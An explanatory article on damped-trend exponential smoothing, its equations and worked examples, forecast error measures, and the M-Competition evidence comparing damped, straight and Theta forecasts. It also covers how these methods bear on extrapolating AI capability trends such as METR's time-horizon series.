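# Damped-trend forecasting, the forecasting competitions, and extrapolating AI progress

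## What is a damped trend, and how does it differ from extending the line?

Damped-trend forecasting is a statistical method that continues a quantity's recent rise or fall but makes each further step smaller than the one before by a constant factor, so that the forecast levels off. It was invented to correct the practice of extending trends at full strength. The standard version comes from *Forecasting Trends in Time Series* (Gardner and McKenzie, 1985), and it became a common benchmark in business and economic forecasting after doing well in competitions that compared many methods on large collections of data. AI researchers mostly extend trends at full strength, for instance in the computing power used to train models, benchmark scores and the length of the tasks that models can complete.

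If a shop sells 60, 70, 80, 90 and then 100 units in successive years, a no-change forecast puts every future year at 100. Straight extrapolation adds 10 units every year, so it forecasts 110, 120 and 130 for the next three years and 200 for the tenth. A damped trend with a damping factor of 0.8 multiplies the previous year's increase by 0.8, so it adds 8 units in the first year, 6.4 in the second and about 5.1 in the third. Its forecasts are 108, 114.4 and 119.5 for those years and about 136 for the tenth, and they never pass 140.

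The word "naive" can mean either of the first two forecasts. Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir (2022), in *Forecast evaluation for data scientists*, follow forecasters in using it for the last observed value repeated. But *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which places AI models on a common capability scale, uses "naive extrapolation" for carrying a trend of 0.55 units a year forward for three years. For the shop's tenth year, one meaning gives 100 and the other gives 200. "No-change forecast" is a clearer name for the repeated last value. Here, "straight extrapolation" will mean extending the fitted trend at full strength, on whichever scale the forecaster fitted it. This includes a straight line on a logarithmic scale, even though it is an exponential curve on an ordinary one.

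On some series, nothing beats the no-change forecast. In a random walk, each value equals the previous one plus noise that averages zero, so past values don't help predict the direction of the next step. Hewamalage and colleagues simulated such a series and ran three machine-learning methods on it. The no-change forecast had a typical error of 0.96, against 0.98 for a neural network and about 1.00 for the other two methods. Exchange rates and share prices behave much like this, so any method that projects a trend first has to beat the no-change forecast.

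### Smoothing a level and a trend

The damped trend is a small change to an older technique, exponential smoothing. Gardner (2005), in *Exponential smoothing*, traces smoothing to Robert Brown, who built a submarine-tracking model for the US Navy in 1944 and later adapted it to forecast demand for spare parts. The technique keeps a running estimate of where the series stands, called the level, and moves it part of the way towards each new observation. An observation's weight shrinks geometrically with age but never reaches zero.

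In the 1950s Charles Holt, working separately, added a second running estimate for the trend, meaning the amount by which the level changes per period. Holt's method has three equations. Here $y_t$ is the observation at time $t$, $\ell_t$ the level, $b_t$ the trend, and $\hat{y}_{t+h}$ the forecast for $h$ periods ahead:

$$\ell_t = (1-\alpha)(\ell_{t-1} + b_{t-1}) + \alpha y_t$$

$$b_t = (1-\beta)\,b_{t-1} + \beta(\ell_t - \ell_{t-1})$$

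$$\hat{y}_{t+h} = \ell_t + h\,b_t$$

The first equation averages the new observation with the method's prediction for it. The second averages the latest change in the level with the previous trend. The constants α and β, both between 0 and 1, set how quickly the two estimates respond to new data. The third equation extrapolates in a straight line, adding $h$ full steps to forecast $h$ periods ahead.

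In their textbook section *7.2 Trend methods*, Rob Hyndman and George Athanasopoulos fit Holt's method to the yearly number of air passengers in Australia from 1990 to 2016. The fitted β is so small that the trend stays close to 2.1 million passengers a year throughout. The final level is 72.5 million, and the forecasts rise by 2.1 million each year to reach 83 million in the fifth.

Gardner and McKenzie inserted one more number, the damping factor φ, wherever the old trend carries forward:

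$$\ell_t = (1-\alpha)(\ell_{t-1} + \phi b_{t-1}) + \alpha y_t$$

$$b_t = (1-\beta)\,\phi b_{t-1} + \beta(\ell_t - \ell_{t-1})$$

$$\hat{y}_{t+h} = \ell_t + (\phi + \phi^2 + \dots + \phi^h)\,b_t$$

φ shrinks both the steps of the forecast and, every period, the trend estimate itself, unless new data push the estimate back up. Suppose the shop's level is 100 and its trend 10, with φ = 0.8, α = 0.5 and β = 0.2. The forecast for next year is 108. If sales are exactly 108, the new level is 108 and the new trend is 8. If sales are 104, the level becomes 106 and the trend 7.6. If they are 110, the level becomes 109 and the trend 8.2, still below the original 10.

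### What the damping factor does

The ceiling of 140 follows from the forecast equation. Write $S$ for the sum φ + φ² + ... + φ^h. Multiplying by φ shifts every term along by one place, so subtracting φS from S cancels everything except the first term and the last:

$$S - \phi S = \phi - \phi^{h+1}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad S = \frac{\phi\,(1-\phi^h)}{1-\phi}$$

When φ lies between 0 and 1, $\phi^h$ dwindles to nothing as $h$ grows, and the forecast approaches

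$$\ell_t + \frac{\phi}{1-\phi}\,b_t$$

With φ = 0.8, the fraction is 4, and the limit is 100 + 4 × 10 = 140. The forecast therefore rises by four periods' worth of current growth in total, spread over all future periods. With φ = 0.9 the total is nine periods' worth, and with φ = 0.98 it is forty-nine.

| φ | 1 step ahead | 3 steps | 10 steps | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
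| 0.8 | 108 | 119.5 | 135.7 | 140 |
| 0.9 | 109 | 124.4 | 158.6 | 190 |
| 0.98 | 109.8 | 128.8 | 189.6 | 590 |
| 1 | 110 | 130 | 200 | none |
| 1.1 | 111 | 136.4 | 275.3 | none |

At φ = 0, the trend vanishes and the method becomes Brown's simple smoothing, which forecasts a flat line at the current level. This matches the no-change forecast only if α = 1, because otherwise the level is an average that includes older values. At φ = 1, the equations become Holt's. When φ is above 1, each step is bigger than the last and the forecast grows exponentially, which Gardner and McKenzie thought "probably a dangerous option" in a system that runs without supervision.

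A value of φ is specific to the length of the period. A factor of 0.98 a month sounds like hardly any damping, but over twelve months it shrinks the step to 0.98¹², or about 78%, of its original size. The method recomputes the limit after every observation, and the limit is not an estimate of a real ceiling, such as the size of the shop's market. In the example above, sales of 104 would lower the limit from 140 to 136.4, and sales of 110 would raise it to 141.8. Fitting an S-curve, by contrast, involves estimating a fixed ceiling and the inflection point at which growth starts to slow.

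Some software leaves the first step undamped and starts shrinking the trend at the second. The shop's forecasts would then be 110, 118 and 124.4, with a limit of 150. Gardner saw no statistical reason for the change. In practice, the two versions may differ less than they do in this example, because each would be fitted with its own constants.

### Choosing φ and testing the result

Forecasters seldom pick φ by hand. Software tries many combinations of α, β and φ, forecasts each past observation one step ahead from those before it, and keeps the combination with the smallest average squared error. This procedure would choose φ = 1 for the shop's perfectly regular sales, because Holt's method would make no error, while the illustrative factor of 0.8 would forecast at least 2 units too low every year. Gardner and McKenzie intended a strong, steady trend to produce a φ near 1 and a noisy or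 erratic one to produce a lower value. Hyndman and Athanasopoulos usually keep φ between 0.8 and 0.98, because damping is very severe below 0.8 and hard to tell from no damping above 0.98.

A weakness of choosing φ this way is that it relies on small short-range differences, even though the choice greatly affects long-range forecasts. In the shop example, forecasts with factors of 0.9 and 1 differ by a single unit one step ahead, which ordinary noise would easily hide, but by more than 41 units ten steps ahead. With only a handful of observations, the fitting procedure can hardly estimate φ at all.

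For that reason, a good fit to the past is weak evidence that a method forecasts well. A hold-out test is better evidence. The forecaster fits the method to all but the last part of the series, forecasts that part and compares the forecast with the actual data. Gardner and McKenzie did this with 1,001 business, economic and demographic series, holding out the last six observations of each yearly series, eight of each quarterly series and 18 of each monthly series. The damped trend beat Holt's method on average, mainly at longer forecast horizons (more periods ahead). A single hold-out test uses only one starting date, and a method may do well from that date by luck. If the series is long enough, the tester can move the starting date forward step by step and make new forecasts from each date, a design that Hewamalage and colleagues call "rolling origin". In a hindcast, the forecaster chooses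 one past date, forecasts using only the data available then and scores the result against what followed.

### Measuring the miss

To compare methods across series of very different sizes, testers need an error measure that doesn't depend on the units. Suppose the shop's sales in the tenth year turn out to be 150. The straight extrapolation of 200 was 50 too high, and the no-change forecast of 100 was 50 too low. The damped forecast of 135.7 was 14.3 too low.

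The mean absolute percentage error, or MAPE, is the average size of the misses, each taken as a percentage of the actual value. Here it is 33% for both of the larger misses and 9.5% for the damped forecast. The percentage becomes infinite or enormous when actual values are zero or close to it. MAPE also penalizes high forecasts more than low ones, because for a quantity that cannot go below zero, a low forecast can miss by at most 100%, while a high one can miss by any percentage.

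Symmetric MAPE divides the miss by the average of the forecast and the actual value instead. Cerqueira (2025), in *ModelRadar*, gives a formula equivalent to

$$\text{sMAPE} = 100\% \times \text{average of } \frac{|F - A|}{(|F| + |A|)/2}$$

where $F$ is a forecast, $A$ is the actual value, and the average runs over all the forecasts. In spite of the name it treats the two 50-unit misses differently. The forecast of 200 scores 50/175, or 29%, and the forecast of 100 scores 50/125, or 40%. Overshooting costs less than undershooting by the same amount. *Horizon-resolved Forecastability of Time Series via Auto Mutual Information* (2026) leaves the measure out on this ground, and also because minimising it can reward degenerate forecasts. For a contest between damped and straight trends the asymmetry matters, since a straight extrapolation of a rising series is always the higher of the two when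 both start from the same level and trend. If anything, then, symmetric MAPE is lenient towards straight extrapolation.

*Another look at measures of forecast accuracy* (Hyndman and Koehler, 2006) proposed the mean absolute scaled error, or MASE, to avoid both problems. It divides a forecast's average miss by the average miss of one-step no-change forecasts on the past data. The shop's sales changed by 10 units a year, so the 50-unit misses both score 5 and the damped forecast scores 1.43. For seasonal data, the no-change forecast repeats the value from the same season a year earlier. A score above 1 doesn't by itself mean that a method did worse than the no-change forecast, because the error of a forecast ten years ahead is divided by errors made one year ahead.

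On series that grow very fast, MASE makes later errors look huge because it divides them by a figure based on old, small changes. Taking logarithms first avoids this, but Hewamalage and colleagues warn that on exponential trends it greatly reduces the apparent size of errors. A forecast ten times too high, for example, misses by only one unit on a base-10 scale. Most AI series grow this fast, so the choice of measure can change how bad a forecast looks.

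### Why it matters for AI

People extrapolate AI trends partly because the trends have been regular. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes how the research organisations Epoch AI and METR track training compute, benchmark results and efficiency and project them forward. It notes that similar methods worked reasonably well for Moore's law, the long-run doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, but that extrapolation assumes continuity and cannot predict a breakthrough or a plateau. A damped trend cannot predict them either; it builds in a gradual slowdown whether or not anyone has found a reason for one.

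One especially prominent METR series tracks a model's time horizon, which Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025), with colleagues at METR, defined as the time skilled people need for tasks the model completes half the time. They put the best models of early 2025 at around 50 minutes and found that the figure had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026 the forecaster Ajeya Cotra used this trend to predict the time horizon at the end of that year. As Cotra (2026) recounts in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, the long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours, but Cotra guessed 24 because progress might have sped up. By early March a new model already had an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours. The estimate was very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, but Cotra judged the January forecast much too conservative. Damping the long-run trend would have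 made the forecast even lower.

Others expect the curve to flatten. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) fits an S-curve to METR's data and forecasts a plateau in the near future, unless there is another breakthrough as large as reasoning models. It compares curves by how well they match the data they were fitted to, which is weaker evidence than a hold-out test. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that improvement was still fast and was getting harder to measure.

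Damped and straight-line forecasts differ widely within a few years. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* converts its straight-line forecast of capability into a time horizon of 17 weeks by October 2028, with a 95% interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks, and cautions that the method ignores whatever drives the trend. If damping multiplies the yearly gain by 0.8 each year, starting with the first, capability rises by 1.07 units over the three years instead of 1.65, and the paper's conversion gives a time horizon of about two weeks.

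## What did the forecasting competitions find about damped and straight trends?

A forecasting competition is a large-scale hold-out test in which many entrants forecast the same hundreds or thousands of series. The best-known are the M-Competitions, which Spyros Makridakis has organised since 1982. Three of them (the first, M3 and M4) allow a direct comparison of the damped trend with Holt's method on large collections of series. The damped trend had a lower average error in all three, by roughly 7 to 14% when Holt's method had sensible starting values. The forecasts ran up to six years ahead for yearly series, eight quarters for quarterly series and 18 months for monthly series. The gain was slight for the first step or two.

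### From 111 series to 1,001

In 1979 Makridakis and Michèle Hibon told the Royal Statistical Society that simple forecasting methods had done well against much more sophisticated ones on 111 series. Statisticians at the time replied that such results were not possible, according to the organisers' own history, the University of Nicosia's *M1 competition*.

The follow-up study addressed some of the objections. One person had run all the methods in 1979, so a sophisticated method might have lost only because no expert ran it. In the follow-up, experts ran the methods they knew. *The Accuracy of Extrapolation (Time Series) Methods* (Makridakis, Andersen and colleagues, 1982) lists this and six other changes, including more series, longer forecast horizons, more error measures and a new way of choosing starting values for exponential smoothing. The new starting values later turned out to have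 hurt Holt's method badly.

The M-Competition, as it became known, used 1,001 series: 181 yearly, 203 quarterly and 617 monthly. They covered company and industry sales, national economies and populations. The organisers picked them for variety, not at random, so the averages may not hold for another collection. The experts ran 24 methods. The slowest was the Box-Jenkins approach, in which an analyst studies how a series correlates with its own past and builds a model for it by hand. That took more than an hour per series, so the organisers let the experts on this and two other methods forecast only every ninth series. This subset also has 111 series, but they are not the same ones as in 1979.

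Nobody entered the damped trend, which Gardner and McKenzie published three years later. The closest entry was FORSYS, a commercial system by R. Lewandowski. According to Gardner and McKenzie, it reduced the trend as the forecast horizon grew, and reduced it faster on noisier series.

Simple smoothing, which projects no trend, and Holt's method both did well one or two periods ahead. Holt's method still did relatively well at three to six periods, but FORSYS was best from seven periods onwards. Makridakis and colleagues suspected that the no-change forecast and simple smoothing did so well against the sophisticated methods because some of those methods extrapolated too much trend.

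They also ranked the methods on each series and averaged the ranks. Over the whole collection, the average ranks of Holt's method and simple smoothing differed by only 0.01, so on this measure projecting a straight trend was no better than projecting none. Holt's method ranked higher than simple smoothing on yearly and quarterly series and lower on monthly ones, which made up more than 60% of the collection.

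Neither the period nor the fitting seems to explain the poor forecasts from Holt's method. The oil shock and recession of 1974 interrupted many trends, and Makridakis and colleagues had expected forecasts for the years before 1974 to be more accurate than those for the years after, but they found no significant difference. Software chooses α and β by how well they forecast one step ahead, so the researchers also refitted Holt's method separately for each forecast horizon, using for the 18-month forecast the constants that had worked best 18 months ahead. This made no significant difference either. Better fitting cannot make Holt's method weaken a trend with distance, because the method has no setting for that.

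The *Journal of Forecasting* invited 14 outside experts to comment, and seven did. Newbold objected to settling so complex an issue with a single competition, according to the University of Nicosia's summary. In *Commentary on the Makridakis Time Series Competition (M-Competition)*, Armstrong and Lusk (1983) objected that each entry combined many choices, such as how to start the method, estimate the trend and handle the seasons, so nobody could tell which choice had earned a good score. FORSYS might have done well because it damped trends or for some other reason. They recommended varying one component at a time, and one hypothesis they proposed testing was that weakening the trend at longer forecast horizons improves accuracy. Gardner, one of the seven commentators, already thought so. Most methods other than FORSYS, especially those with a linear trend, had tended to overshoot at long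 horizons.

### Holt's method with and without damping

In 1985, Gardner and McKenzie ran the kind of test that Armstrong and Lusk had asked for. They applied Holt's method, with and without a damping factor, to the same 1,001 series as the original competition, with the same hidden values and seasonal adjustments. The table gives the absolute percentage errors, first as means (the MAPE) and then as medians. "Holt, refitted" is their own run of Holt's method, and "Holt, 1982" is the version in the original competition.

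| Periods ahead | Holt, 1982, mean | Holt, refitted, mean | Damped, mean | Holt, 1982, median | Holt, refitted, median | Damped, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.7 | 8.7 | 8.3 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.2 |
| 3 | 13.3 | 12.8 | 12.1 | 5.6 | 6.1 | 5.9 |
| 6 | 21.6 | 19.7 | 17.9 | 9.2 | 9.1 | 9.3 |
| 8 | 24.8 | 20.0 | 17.7 | 9.8 | 9.5 | 9.0 |
| 12 | 23.9 | 19.9 | 16.7 | 9.9 | 10.2 | 9.3 |
| 18 | 48.3 | 24.8 | 21.7 | 13.6 | 13.0 | 11.9 |
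| Overall | 22.9 | 18.1 | 16.2 | 8.8 | 8.8 | 8.4 |

The rows do not all cover the same series. Yearly series drop out after six periods and quarterly ones after eight, so the last rows before the overall figures cover only monthly series. This is why the error can be lower at twelve periods than at six.

Damping lowered the overall mean from 18.1 to 16.2, about a tenth. The reduction was 0.4 percentage points one period ahead and a little over 3 points at 12 and 18 months.

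The damped trend's error was 6.7 points lower than the published Holt figure of 22.9, but 4.8 of those points came from a change in the starting values. Exponential smoothing needs an initial level and trend. The 1982 team got them by running the method backwards from the end of each series, which often produced negative initial forecasts and distorted the choice of α and β. Gardner and McKenzie instead fitted a straight line to the data and used its intercept and slope. At 18 months, this change cut the error of Holt's method from 48.3 to 24.8, and damping removed another 3.1 points.

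The medians fell much less, from 8.8 to 8.4 overall. On a typical series the choice of method hardly mattered, and at four and six periods ahead Holt's method was slightly better. Most of the gain in the mean must therefore have come from a minority of series on which the straight line overshot badly, an error that MAPE weights heavily.

The subset of 111 series gave a similar result overall, with a mean of 16.1 for the damped trend and 18.9 for the refitted Holt's method. At 18 months, however, the damped trend had the worse median, 15.5 against 13.6. That comparison used only 68 monthly series, so the difference could easily be noise. The fitted damping factor was below 1 for more than 70% of the quarterly and monthly series in the subset, but for only about 20% of the yearly ones, most of which had strong trends. FORSYS damped every series and had some extremely large errors as a result.

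Makridakis and Hibon (1991), in *Exponential smoothing: The effect of initial values and loss functions*, tested the methods on the 1,001 series again, using several ways of choosing starting values and five fitting criteria. Under the usual criterion, the smallest squared error, the average MAPE of Holt's method ranged from 18.7 to 22.8 depending on the starting values, while the damped trend's stayed between 17.0 and 17.3. Damping therefore also protected users from poor starting values, which many of them didn't know their software had chosen.

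In the same rerun, simple smoothing, which has no trend, scored between 16.9 and 17.0, where lower is better. Six periods ahead, the damped trend still beat simple smoothing, by 18.5 to 19.7, when both started from a fitted line. At 18 months the damped trend did worse, with 27.4 against 26.1, though both beat Holt's method, which scored 33.6. On this collection, a forecaster could have had most of the long-range benefit of damping by ignoring the trend.

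The ranking also depended on the error measure. When Makridakis and Hibon averaged the errors in each series' own units, Holt's method and the damped trend did about equally well, and both were about 20% better than simple smoothing. That average depends mostly on the few series with the largest values, so it is hardly a fairer test than percentages. Still, the first competition's case against straight trends rests partly on the use of percentage errors. *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy* advises against every error measure used in the M-Competition or M3.

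### M3 and the Theta method

The second competition, M2, ran in real time and let forecasters ask the companies involved for background information, but it had only 29 series, too few to show much about damping. M3, whose results Makridakis and Hibon published in 2000, had 3,003 series: 645 yearly, 756 quarterly, 1,428 monthly and 174 others. Entrants forecast the same distances ahead as in 1982, and this time the methods included the damped trend. The organisers scored the forecasts by symmetric MAPE. In their results, the no-change forecast includes a seasonal adjustment, and "average of three" means the mean of the forecasts from simple smoothing, Holt's method and the damped trend.

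| M3 series | No-change | Holt | Damped | Average of three | Theta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly, up to 6 years | 17.9 | 19.3 | 17.2 | 17.1 | 17.0 |
| Quarterly, up to 8 quarters | 10.0 | 10.7 | 9.3 | 9.2 | 9.0 |
| Monthly, up to 18 months | 16.9 | 15.4 | 14.6 | 14.5 | 13.9 |
| All | 15.5 | 14.6 | 13.6 | 13.5 | 13.0 |

The damped trend beat Holt's method by 7% overall and by more than 10% on the yearly and quarterly series, where Holt's method did worse than the no-change forecast. On a rising series, MAPE favours the damped trend, while symmetric MAPE favours the straight trend. The damped trend won under both measures, so bias in the measure cannot explain its whole lead.

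The lowest symmetric MAPE in M3 belonged to a newcomer, the Theta method of Assimakopoulos and Nikolopoulos. Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2019), in *Some forecasting principles from the M4 competition*, set out how it works. The forecaster first fits a straight line to the whole series and notes its slope, τ. Next, the forecaster subtracts a line with half that slope from the data, forecasts the remainder with simple smoothing, and adds the half-slope line back. With $\ell_t$ as the resulting level at the end of the data, the forecast is

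$$\hat{y}_{t+h} = \ell_t + \frac{\tau}{2}\,h$$

For the shop whose sales rose by 10 units a year to 100, Theta forecasts 105, 110 and 115 for the next three years and 150 for the tenth. A damped trend with a factor of 0.8 starts higher, at 108, but rises by a smaller amount each year and is below Theta's forecast from the sixth year on.

Theta weakens the trend once and then extends what is left in a straight line, so its forecasts never level off. Castle and colleagues count it as support for their first principle of forecasting, which is to dampen trends. It supports projecting less than the full trend, but it is not evidence that forecasts should flatten out. M3 was also poorly suited to testing whether they should. By the twentieth year, Theta would put the shop's sales at 200 and the damped trend would put them just under 140, but M3's yearly forecasts stopped at the sixth year.

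The differences among the leading methods are too small to be good evidence that one is better than another. On M3's yearly series, the original Theta entry scored 16.97, a later implementation scored 16.62, and the implementation by Castle and colleagues scored 16.72. Scores for the same method thus vary by more than the gap between the original entry and the damped trend. On ordinary MAPE, a commercial package called ForecastX beat Theta over the whole competition, with 17.35 against 17.42. The two-point gap between Holt's method and the others on yearly data is much larger than these differences.

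### Averaging several forecasts

In the competitions, an average of several methods also repeatedly did better than most of the methods in it. In 1982 Makridakis and colleagues averaged six methods, including simple smoothing and Holt's method, and the average beat each of the six overall. When they gave more weight to the methods that had fitted the past better, the average did worse than with equal weights.

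In Armstrong and Lusk's collection of comments, Gardner objected that the average of six methods led on MAPE and ranks but not on the median or squared errors, and that running all six was a nuisance. Later results support averaging more strongly. On M3, a program that selects an exponential smoothing model for each series scored a symmetric MAPE of 13.07, and one that selects a Box-Jenkins type of model scored 13.57. The plain average of their forecasts scored 12.77, which matches Theta's score to within rounding error when both are recalculated the same way.

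Some of this success may come from implicit damping. Simple smoothing forecasts a flat line and Holt's method a straight slope, so if both start from the same level, their average is a line with half the slope, which is close to what Theta forecasts. The average of three in the table above also includes the damped trend, so it projects a little more or less than half the trend, depending on the forecast horizon and the damping factor.

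### M4

M4 was far larger. According to the University of Nicosia's *M4 competition*, it ran from January to the end of May 2018, with 100,000 series and €27,000 in prizes. Yearly, quarterly and monthly series made up 95% of the collection, and entrants again forecast six years, eight quarters or 18 months ahead. For the others, the distance was 13 weeks, 14 days or 48 hours. The organisers ran the older methods themselves as benchmarks, with these scores on symmetric MAPE:

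| M4 series | No-change | Holt | Damped | Average of three | Theta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly, up to 6 years | 16.3 | 16.4 | 15.2 | 14.8 | 14.6 |
| Quarterly, up to 8 quarters | 11.0 | 10.9 | 10.2 | 10.2 | 10.3 |
| Monthly, up to 18 months | 14.4 | 14.8 | 13.5 | 13.4 | 13.0 |
| All | 13.6 | 13.8 | 12.7 | 12.6 | 12.3 |

Damping improved on Holt's method by about 8% overall, and by 6 to 9% for each of the three main frequencies. On this measure, Holt's straight trend was again no better than the no-change forecast. M4 also scored entrants by MASE, which compares their errors with the past changes in each series. By MASE, Holt's method beat the no-change forecast, 1.77 to 1.91, and the damped trend beat both, at 1.68. So the trends in M4 did contain useful information, but Holt's method projected too much of them.

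Castle and colleagues checked how stable the rankings were on the yearly data by forecasting one year ahead from twelve successive starting points. Scores varied about as much from one starting point to the next in M4 as in M3, although M4 had 23,000 yearly series and M3 only 645. The order of the methods sometimes changed too. Series that end at around the same time share the same booms and recessions, which would explain why adding more of them does little to make the results more stable.

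Castle and colleagues also built a simplified relative of Theta to learn why Theta works. It takes the average past change, halves it, and projects that from the last observation, with one small correction for recent noise. They describe the halving as arbitrary, but the method did well enough that they proposed it as a new benchmark, alongside a version of Theta that uses logarithms for most series. They preferred logarithms for about 97% of the yearly series, and with logarithms the method halves a growth rate instead of a yearly amount.

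The method that won M4 (Smyl, 2020) was a hybrid of exponential smoothing and a neural network, trained together. The smoothing equations tracked the level and seasonal pattern of each series, while the network learned from many series at once to predict trends, including curved ones. The hybrid's symmetric MAPE was 11.4, about 9% lower than that of the three-method average and 10% lower than that of the damped trend. Switching from a straight trend to a damped one, which adds only one parameter, had reduced the error by almost as much.

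The M4 organisers had predicted that complex methods would again fail to beat simple ones, but *Learnings from Kaggle's Forecasting Competitions* (Bojer and Meldgaard, 2020) points out that the two best entries were both complex. The runner-up used decision trees and, like the winner, drew on patterns across many series. Both entries also included classical forecasting methods. The six pure machine-learning entries did badly. *The M4 Competition* (2018) reports that none of them beat the average of three exponential smoothing methods, and only one beat the no-change forecast.

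M4 was also the first of these contests to include prediction intervals, which were meant to contain the actual value 95% of the time. Each interval was scored by adding its width to a penalty of 40 times the distance by which the actual value fell outside it, scaled to the series, so both very wide intervals and narrow ones that missed scored badly. Most forecasting methods had long produced intervals that were too narrow, but those from the two most accurate entries in M4 contained the actual value very close to 95% of the time.

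Damping affects prediction intervals as well as central forecasts. Gardner and McKenzie showed that Holt's method and the damped trend each correspond to a standard statistical model, which can be used to compute the spread of future errors. In the model for Holt's method, a surprise in today's data changes the trend permanently, so its effect on the forecast grows with every period, whereas in the damped model the effect levels off. The damped trend therefore gives much narrower intervals at long horizons, and they will be too narrow if the trend persists.

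The M4 collection has limits that matter for comparing trends. The organisers removed the names of the variables, and the dates of the series were unknown and varied, so forecasters had to extrapolate without knowing what a series measured or why it was growing. Bojer and Meldgaard recount that some practitioners also complained to the organisers that M4 had too few weekly, daily and hourly series to represent business forecasting and left out useful outside information, such as the links between series. The organisers accepted both points and designed M5 in response.

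### M5, M6 and pretrained models

*The M5 Accuracy competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2020) reports the results of a contest to forecast daily unit sales at ten Walmart stores, 28 days ahead. The 42,840 series ranged from single products in single stores up to total sales. Entrants also had prices and a calendar of events. The winner used decision trees and improved on the best exponential smoothing benchmark by about 22%.

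That large gain has little to do with trends, because over 28 days a trend in shop sales matters much less than weekdays, promotions and days on which a product doesn't sell at all. Bojer and Meldgaard had compared M4 with six earlier business contests, two of them also about Walmart, on Kaggle, a website for data-science competitions. In most of the six, the series had weaker trends and were harder to predict than those in M4. M5 therefore provides a good deal of evidence about the value of prices, calendars and related series, but almost none about whether to damp trends.

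M6 provides even less evidence about damped and straight trends, because entrants forecast relative returns, which have almost no lasting trend to damp or extend. Every four weeks from early 2022 to early 2023, they gave probabilities for how 100 shares and funds would rank by their returns over the next four weeks. Fewer than a quarter of the teams did better than a benchmark that gave each asset an equal chance of landing in each fifth of the ranking.

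The newest alternatives to the damped trend are pretrained time-series models, such as Amazon's Chronos-2 and Google's TimesFM 2.5, both released in 2025. A developer trains a large neural network once on a huge collection of series, and the model then forecasts new series without being fitted to them. On GIFT-Eval, a public set of forecasting tests from Salesforce, the leading pretrained models have clearly lower average errors than exponential smoothing, so the damped trend is no longer among the most accurate general-purpose methods.

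These tests, though, are only indirect evidence on the choice between damped and straight trends. The exponential smoothing program in GIFT-Eval picks a form for each series, with or without damping, so its score mixes the two. Many of the tests use hourly or daily data, in which repeating patterns usually matter more than the trend. M4's yearly series would be more relevant, but Google included M4 data in the training of the first TimesFM, so its training data already contained the values it would have to forecast. A fair test needs values that did not yet exist when the developer trained the model.

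## Why does damping reduce forecast error on average?

Damping lowered the average error of Holt's method by about a tenth in the M-Competitions, and there are three common explanations. The first is that a fitted slope is partly noise, which the forecast multiplies by the number of periods ahead. This justifies a shallower line. The second is that trends end, and only this justifies a forecast that levels off. The third is that a method with a damping factor can adapt to more kinds of series. This is the weakest explanation, because it doesn't explain why projecting less of the trend should be more accurate.

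### Noise in the slope

Suppose a shop's sales follow a straight line plus independent noise with standard deviation σ, and a forecaster fits a line to $n$ years of data by least squares. The variance of the fitted slope around the true one is

$$v = \frac{12\,\sigma^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

With ten years of data and σ = 18 units, $v$ is about 4, so the fitted slope is typically wrong by about 2 units a year. This hardly matters one year ahead, because the ordinary noise is nine times larger. Ten years ahead, it adds an error of about 20 units.

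The forecaster can reduce this error by using what other series have in common. Suppose the true slopes in a collection have mean $m$ and variance $\tau^2$. A fitted slope $\hat{b}$ equals the true slope $b$ plus an estimation error $e$ with variance $v$. Instead of projecting $\hat{b}$, the forecaster keeps only a fraction $k$ of its distance from the mean and projects $m + k(\hat{b} - m)$. The error in this slope is

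$$m + k(\hat{b}-m) - b = k\,e - (1-k)(b-m)$$

If the estimation error is unrelated to the true slope, the mean squared error is $k^2 v + (1-k)^2\tau^2$. It is smallest when $kv = (1-k)\tau^2$, which gives the shrinkage factor

$$k = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + v}$$

Here $k$ is the variance of the true slopes divided by the variance of the fitted slopes. It is near 0 when the fitted slopes differ mostly because of noise, and near 1 when they differ mostly because the series really grow at different rates.

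Now suppose the true slopes also have a standard deviation of 2 units, so that $\tau^2$ and $v$ are both 4 and $k$ is one half. If the slopes in the collection average zero, the best slope to project from a fitted slope of 4 is 2. Ten years ahead, the typical error from the slope is 20 units with either the full fitted slope or no slope, and 14 units with half the slope. The full slope and no slope give equal typical errors exactly when the best fraction is one half. The M4 results on symmetric MAPE were a little like this, since Holt's method and the no-change forecast had almost the same error and Theta, which keeps half the slope, beat both. The resemblance is loose, because these methods also differ in how they estimate the level.

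The formula pulls a slope towards the average for the collection, which may not be zero. Exchange rates have an average trend close to zero, but most yearly economic series grow. If the average slope were 8 units a year and the variances stayed the same, the best projection from a fitted slope of 4 would be 6, which is steeper than the fitted line. A forecaster who still shrank the slope towards zero should keep $(m^2+\tau^2)/(m^2+\tau^2+v)$ of it, or 94%. The choice of comparison series can therefore affect the projection more than the noise does.

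People seem to make a similar adjustment by eye. In *Trend Damping*, Harvey and Reimers (2013) showed online participants graphs of 50 past values and asked them to mark the next eight. Participants forecast too low on steep upward series, but too high on shallow or flattening ones. A third experiment found both errors even when each person saw only one series, so seeing other graphs could not have caused them. Harvey and Reimers concluded that people pull their forecasts towards a growth rate typical of their environment. The experiments tested human judgement, so they don't show that the adjustment improves forecasts of real data. Harvey and Reimers recount better evidence from earlier work by Collopy and Armstrong, whose rule-based forecasting system became more accurate when its rules damped noisier series more heavily, as the shrinkage formula implies.

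### Halving a slope and damping it

The factor $k$ is the same at every forecast horizon, so if noise in the slope were the only problem, the best forecast would be a straight line with a reduced slope, and it would never level off. The Theta method makes forecasts of this kind.

This was hard to see in the original description of Theta, which Hyndman and Billah (2001), in *Unmasking the Theta method*, found difficult to follow because it ran to several pages of algebra. Theta averages the fitted line, extended at its full slope, with a flat forecast from simple smoothing. The smoothing is applied to the series after every deviation from the line has been doubled. Hyndman and Billah showed that this is equivalent to simple smoothing with a constant drift, a fixed amount added each period, equal to half the fitted slope.

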